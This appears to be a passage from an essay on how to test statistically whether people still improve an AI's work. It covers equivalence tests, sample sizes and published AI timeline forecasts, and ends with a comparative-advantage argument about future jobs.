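Finally, the tester sets a margin below which a contribution is too small to matter. Two percentage points might be reasonable for tax returns, but the margin for aircraft designs has to be much smaller, because an improvement from 90 to 92 per cent safe would matter enormously.

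### Why finding no difference is not enough

In a small trial with 100 tax returns in each condition, the AI alone might get 90 right and the team 92. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the human contribution would run from about −6 to +10 points, so the tester could truthfully report no significant difference. But a contribution of +10 would mean that the accountants corrected every mistake the AI made. A tester who wanted to claim that people have nothing to add could get this result by running a small enough trial.

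An equivalence test starts from the assumption that people make a difference at least as large as the margin, whereas an ordinary test starts from the assumption that they make none. In both cases, the data have to provide evidence against the starting assumption. With a margin of 2 points, the tester declares the two conditions equivalent only if the whole confidence interval lies between −2 and +2. Testers usually choose a 90 per cent interval, which leaves a 5 per cent risk of error at each end.

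DeepMind's wording, "virtually identically", requires both limits. But if the question is whether people can improve the AI's results, only the upper limit matters. A team that scores 8 points below the AI is not equivalent to it, but it hasn't improved the AI's work either. A one-sided test would pass the AI as long as the interval's upper end stayed below +2. A result of −8 should still make the tester suspicious of the working arrangement.

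Some existing data meet this stricter standard. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) reanalysed 8,723 readings of chest X-rays and possible melanomas in six settings. In every setting, clinicians with AI did better than clinicians without it but worse than the AI alone. On a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1, clinicians with AI scored between 0.014 and 0.033 lower than the AI alone. Based on the paper's standard errors, the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent interval for the clinicians' improvement over the AI is below zero in all six settings. This is fairly good evidence that these clinicians, working in this way, did not improve the AI's average score, which is a stronger result than failing to find an improvement. One weakness is that some clinicians judged the same case more than once and may have remembered it.

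Khosravi and Huo designed their method for an employer deciding whether to keep a human-AI team. Under their rule, the employer keeps the team only if the data show that it beats both the person alone and the AI alone. This may suit an employer, but it would be a bad rule for declaring superintelligence, because a study too small to show anything would be counted as evidence that people can't improve the result.

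Careless measurement is also more dangerous in an equivalence test. If judges mark half the returns by guesswork, real differences shrink towards zero, which helps the AI pass. The tester can guard against this by slipping in returns with known mistakes, along with corrected copies. If the judges don't score the corrected copies higher, they wouldn't have noticed an accountant's corrections either.

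### How many tasks does it take?

To tell a 90 per cent success rate from a 92 per cent one, with 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power, the number of tasks needed in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200.

If each return takes an hour, one accountant would need about a year and a half to do the team's half of the trial. Other versions of the test need more or fewer tasks.

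| What the tester wants to show | True success rates (AI alone, team) | Tasks per condition |
|---|---|---|
| People make a difference, at 5% significance | 90%, 92% | 3,200 |
| People make a difference, at 0.5% significance | 90%, 92% | 5,400 |
| People add less than 2 points | 90%, 90% | 2,800 |
| People add less than 2 points | 90%, 91% | 10,600 |
| People add less than 1 point | 90%, 90% | 11,100 |

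The second row uses the stricter standard that *Principles and Guidelines* sets for new claims about cause and effect. The last three rows are one-sided equivalence tests with a 5 per cent risk of wrongly passing the AI.

The test needs more tasks as the AI improves, because the margin has to shrink with the AI's failure rate. For an AI that fails 10 per cent of the time, a margin of 2 percentage points is a fifth of its failures. An AI that fails 1 per cent of the time would pass with that margin whatever people could do, because they can add at most 1 point. Keeping the margin at a fifth of failures makes it 0.2 points for this second AI, and showing that people add less than that takes about 31,000 tasks per condition.

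Testers can save a lot of work by comparing two versions of each return. The AI prepares the return, the tester keeps a copy, and the accountant edits the original. If she corrects 3 per cent of the returns and spoils 1 per cent, about 780 returns are enough to detect her net improvement of 2 percentage points. But this tests only one way of working, in which the person edits a finished draft.

A company that already uses human-AI teams needs only the AI's score on the same work. Khosravi and Huo propose having the AI redo a random sample of tasks alone and predicting its score on the rest. Say the team scores 90 on each of five similar tasks, and the company predicts that the AI alone would score 80. The AI redoes one task and scores 85, so the prediction was 5 points too low. Since the company checked only one task in five, it multiplies that error by five. The people's estimated contribution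 is 10 points on each of the four unchecked tasks and 10 − 5 × 5 = −15 on the checked one, for an average of 5. This is correct if the AI would have scored 85 on all five. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

### When people help in only a few domains

A claim about superintelligence covers nearly all cognitive work, so tax returns would be one domain among perhaps hundreds. An overall average can hide the few domains where people still improve the result. But if the AI had to pass a separate test in each of 100 domains, and each test had 80 per cent power, its chance of passing them all would be about two in ten billion, even if people added nothing in any domain.

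Fixing this requires large samples. For an 80 per cent chance of passing all 100 tests, with a 2-point margin and a 90 per cent success rate, each domain needs about 9,100 tasks per condition, or 1.8 million altogether. The tester doesn't need a stricter significance level for each test. As Khosravi and Huo explain for their own two comparisons, a claim that every requirement is met can be wrong only if some requirement isn't, and the test of that requirement already limits the risk to 5 per cent.

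A more practical rule would require the AI to pass in, say, 95 of 100 domains and the tester to name the others. Forecasters could track the number of passes over time, while a hospital or a tax office could look up the result for its own domain. The tester would have to define the domains in advance, because their boundaries can affect the result. If people add 10 points in one of 20 medical specialties and nothing in the rest, the average gain across medicine is 0.5 points, so medicine as a whole passes even though that specialty fails.

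Experts should also be able to suggest where they think they can help, since random sampling can miss rare weaknesses like KataGo's. The tester then has to check their suggestions on fresh tasks, because even if people added nothing, a one-sided test at 5 per cent significance would wrongly indicate a human contribution in about five of 100 domains by chance.

### Is the centaur phase in software nearly over?

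Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about this threshold on a New York Times podcast in February 2026. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Anthropic's Chief on A.I* (2026), he said that software was already in its centaur phase and that the period "may be very brief". He expected AI to take over parts of an engineer's job at first, while engineers moved up to supervise, and he thought demand for them might rise during that time. He worried about the last phase, when AI would do the whole job without people.

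Amodei compared this with chess, where he estimated that the centaur era lasted 15 or 20 years, a little longer than the 11 to 17 years the records suggest. Chess shows that such a phase can end, but the phase lasted more than a decade there, so the comparison doesn't support the prediction that it will be brief. That prediction has to rest on AI improving faster now than chess engines did then.

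The length of the phase depends on how fast an AI improves and how far it must pull ahead of people before they can no longer help. In chess, the best engines took 16 years to get from Kasparov's level to roughly 300 rating points above it, by which time people had probably stopped helping. In Go, AlphaGo Zero gained about 360 points on its predecessor in a few months. The comparison is loose because rating points in the two games don't measure the same skill, but a phase that took 16 years in one game could plausibly take less than a year in another. The doctors who edited OpenAI's medical replies went from clearly improving them to making no measurable difference in seven months.

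Some features of software could make the phase short. Agents can run tests and find out within minutes whether their code works. Companies can train new models on the corrections engineers make to older models' code. And since AI developers write software, better coding agents may speed up the development of their successors.

Other features could make it long. Chess players have used the same board for centuries, but people ask for bigger programs when software gets cheaper. In the earlier 50-step project, halving the AI's 2 per cent error rate while doubling the number of steps would leave its success rate almost unchanged, at about 37 per cent (0.99¹⁰⁰). If projects keep growing as the AI improves, a reviewer will go on contributing as much as before. Software also has no fixed rules for winning, because customers change their minds, governments pass new laws, and attackers look for new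 weaknesses.

Software may not have been in a centaur phase when Amodei spoke. On one coding benchmark that Khosravi and Huo cite, agents alone passed 0.67 per cent of the tasks, people alone 18.89 per cent, and teams 31.11 per cent. Teams did best, but people were still much stronger than agents, as in chess before Deep Blue. However, the benchmark was designed for collaboration, so it is weak evidence about ordinary programming, where agents were already far more capable.

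Nine months later, the best model on FrontierCode 2.0 produced changes that a maintainer would merge only about half the time, so a good maintainer could still improve many of them. This doesn't refute Amodei, who gave no date beyond saying that the disruption was happening over "low single digit numbers of years".

Repeated tests would give forecasters firmer evidence than an analogy. Suppose people add 8 points to the best coding agent this year and 4 points next year. If their contribution falls by 4 points a year, it will reach zero a year after that. If it halves every year, it will be down to 2 points by then but never reach zero. The choice of curve matters less if a margin is set in advance. With a margin of 2 points, the two forecast dates are only six months apart.

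### What other forecasts are about

Most published forecasts of advanced AI use thresholds that an AI could cross while people were still improving its results. The AI Futures Project, a group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts the arrival of an "Automated Coder". Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes this as an AI that can replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff. The exact definition is weaker than that suggests, because the AI working alone only has to be as productive as human coders would be without AI. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the threshold as the point where a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

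That choice compares the AI alone with people alone and leaves out the two working together. In a later update from the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that AI now speeds up coding at leading companies by 2 times, and that the speed-up will be 20 times when the Automated Coder arrives. If both thresholds assume the same computing budget, AI alone would then be only as productive as people alone, while the two together would be 20 times as productive, so the company would lose 95 per cent of its output without its engineers.

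Kokotajlo's estimates also give a date. He assumes that the speed-up minus one doubles every five months. It is now 1 and has to reach 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Earlier in 2026 he had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. These dates are sensitive to assumptions. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of the 33 parameters in the earlier model from Kokotajlo's group could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The group's later update addresses this by adding two methods, based on the coding speed-up and on AI companies' revenue, and all three gave similar dates. But its forecasts now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would make the dates later.

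METR, which tests what AI agents can do, forecasts when AI will do 99 per cent of AI research and development. The remaining 1 per cent could still matter a great deal. If it is choosing which experiments to run, people's choices might determine whether the other 99 per cent is worth doing.

The AI Futures Project also has a threshold for superintelligence. An AI has to lead the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice as much as they lead the median professional. If the best people are 4 units above the median on some scale of ability, a superintelligence has to be 12 units above the median. People would probably have little to add to such an AI, but this would be a consequence of its lead rather than part of the definition.

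*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, gives much later dates. It asked AI experts and superforecasters when most of the survey's panellists would agree that AGI exists. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as a commercially available AI that outperforms professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks. The AI must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour.

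Both dates assume that it happens before 2100, which the median respondent thought 80 per cent likely. Once the other 20 per cent is included, the experts' answers imply a 50 per cent chance by roughly the late 2050s.

An AI could meet this definition even if the best tenth of professionals could still improve its work and people were still better at up to a tenth of the tasks in every occupation. It could also fail to meet the definition because it cost six times as much as people, even if they had nothing to add to its work.

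| Threshold | The AI has to | What people might still add | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | Match coders who have no AI | Most of a joint team's output | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, early 2026) |
| 99% automation of AI research | Do all but 1% of the work | The last 1%, which may guide the rest | About 2032 (METR) |
| AGI in the 2026 survey | Beat 90th-percentile professionals at 90% of tasks | Help from better professionals, and the other tasks | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters), if before 2100 |
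| Human obsolescence | Do virtually as well without people as with them | Virtually nothing | None of these forecasts gives a date |

The gap of more than 20 years between the first and third rows partly reflects a difference in scope, since coding is one occupation and the survey's definition covers all mainly non-physical ones. The survey's respondents may also have been too cautious. The median expert predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

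Forecasts of when AI will match people set the earliest date at which people could have nothing to add. For the same tasks, people and tools, human contribution can't reach zero before the AI catches up, because people who were still better could do the work themselves. The proposed test would help estimate how long after that point human contribution reaches zero.

### Could people still have jobs?

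A forecast of zero human contribution, even if correct, would not imply mass unemployment. If an AI is better than a person at both of a company's tasks, the company may still hire people for one task so that it can use the AI on the other, where the AI is more valuable.

| Task | AI, per hour | Person, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Writing reports | 100 | 1 |
| Answering customers' calls | 20 | 10 |

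The company has eight hours of AI time a day and must answer 80 calls. If the AI does everything, it spends four hours on calls and writes 400 reports in the other four. If a person takes the calls, she needs eight hours, and the AI can write 800 reports in that time. Hiring her doubles the number of reports, although she is worse at both tasks and couldn't improve any call or report by working on it with the AI.

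In the time the AI takes to answer one call, it could write five reports. The person could write only a tenth of a report in the time she takes to answer one. Because she gives up less reporting work per call, she has what economists call a comparative advantage in calls, even though the AI answers them twice as fast.

The argument depends on AI time being scarce. An hour of her work saves half an hour of the AI's, so the company will never pay her more than half an hour of AI time costs. If the AI costs $60 an hour, she can earn up to $30, but if more data centres bring the price down to $2, she can earn at most $1. She is still relatively better at calls, and the company would still gain by hiring her at a low enough wage, but she couldn't live on that wage. Managing her might also cost more than her work is worth, or a minimum-wage law might forbid the job.

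Her wage could also rise for a while. If each report sells for $1 and the company can't get more AI time, an hour of that time is worth $100 in reports, and an hour of her work is worth up to $50. High demand for AI's output therefore supports wages until the supply of computing catches up. After that, her pay can fall while the economy as a whole grows quickly. Amodei thinks AI might raise growth in rich countries to 10 or 15 per cent a year, and that distributing the gains could then be harder than producing them.

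Wages may hold up better in work where customers specifically want a person, because cheaper computing isn't a substitute. Ross Douthat, interviewing Amodei, noted that hospitals keep hiring radiologists although AI has been able to read some scans better than they can for a while. Amodei thought patients might not want to hear about cancer from a machine. If so, the number of radiologists employed is a poor guide to whether they still improve the AI's readings.
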